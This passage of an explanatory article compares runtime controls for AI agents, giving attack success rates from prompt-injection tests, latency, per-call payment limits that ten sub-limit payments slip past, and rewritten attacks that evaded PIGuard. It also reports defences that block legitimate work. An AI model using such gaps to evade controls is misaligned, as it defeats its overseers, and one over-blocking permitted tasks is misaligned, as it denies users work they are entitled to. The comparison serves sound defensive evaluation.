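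The contest didn't measure how many legitimate payments such a passport would stop. Participants also chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke acknowledges this and discloses having founded the company that develops the system. The results date from March 2026, but the evaluation describes the agent's model only as "a frontier language model", so it isn't clear whether it was a 2026 model.

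The paper reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision, with 99% of decisions taking no more than 77 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the request over the internet. That would add about 11 seconds to a task with 200 tool calls.

The version tested didn't yet support human approval, although the specification provides for it. It also checked each call separately, so ten payments of €4,820 would all pass a €5,000 limit. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Until both features are available, a company would have to build them itself before using the passport for the €48,200 invoice.

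### Why the results don't make a ranking

In all four tests, software outside the model blocked many harmful actions that the model alone would have let through. Where researchers also measured ordinary work, the cost ranged from almost nothing in Progent's own tests to more than a fifth of all tasks with CaMeL. It would be convenient to rank the systems by these figures, but the tests differ too much:

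| Test | Attack success before the control | Who answers a request for approval | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing | 98.3% | The agent, which always agrees | Ordinary tasks refused, delays, lost records |
| Shi and colleagues, on AgentDojo | 39.9% | A user who always agrees | Tasks completed |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% | Nobody, since the test has no approvals | Tasks completed |
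| Uchibeke | 74.6%, with a permissive passport | Nobody, since the software can't ask | Delay only |

Results for the same system can vary widely between tests. Attacks on Progent succeeded 1.0% of the time in its developers' test, 3.8% in the *SecureClaw* comparison and 7.7% against the attacker that rewrites its text. The four-role system with its sandbox also had a 7.7% rate, but that figure counts disguised commands from an agent that was hostile from the start, whereas Progent's counts planted instructions that misled GPT-4o-mini.

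Ranking controls by attack success alone would also favour those that block legitimate work, such as the passport with a $0 limit. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark with more open-ended tasks. On the new benchmark, most of the defences had very low attack success rates, largely because they also blocked legitimate work. Even the best defence completed only 53.4% of the tasks there, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo.

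A company could learn more by testing its own payment policy on last year's invoices, mixed with copies that have a different amount or bank account, without letting the policy stop any real payments. This would show how many correct payments the policy would hold and how many altered ones it would miss. If it caught all of 1,000 altered invoices, the true miss rate for invoices of that kind would probably be below 0.3%. A forger who learned what the policy checks could still succeed more often, as the rewritten attacks did against PIGuard.
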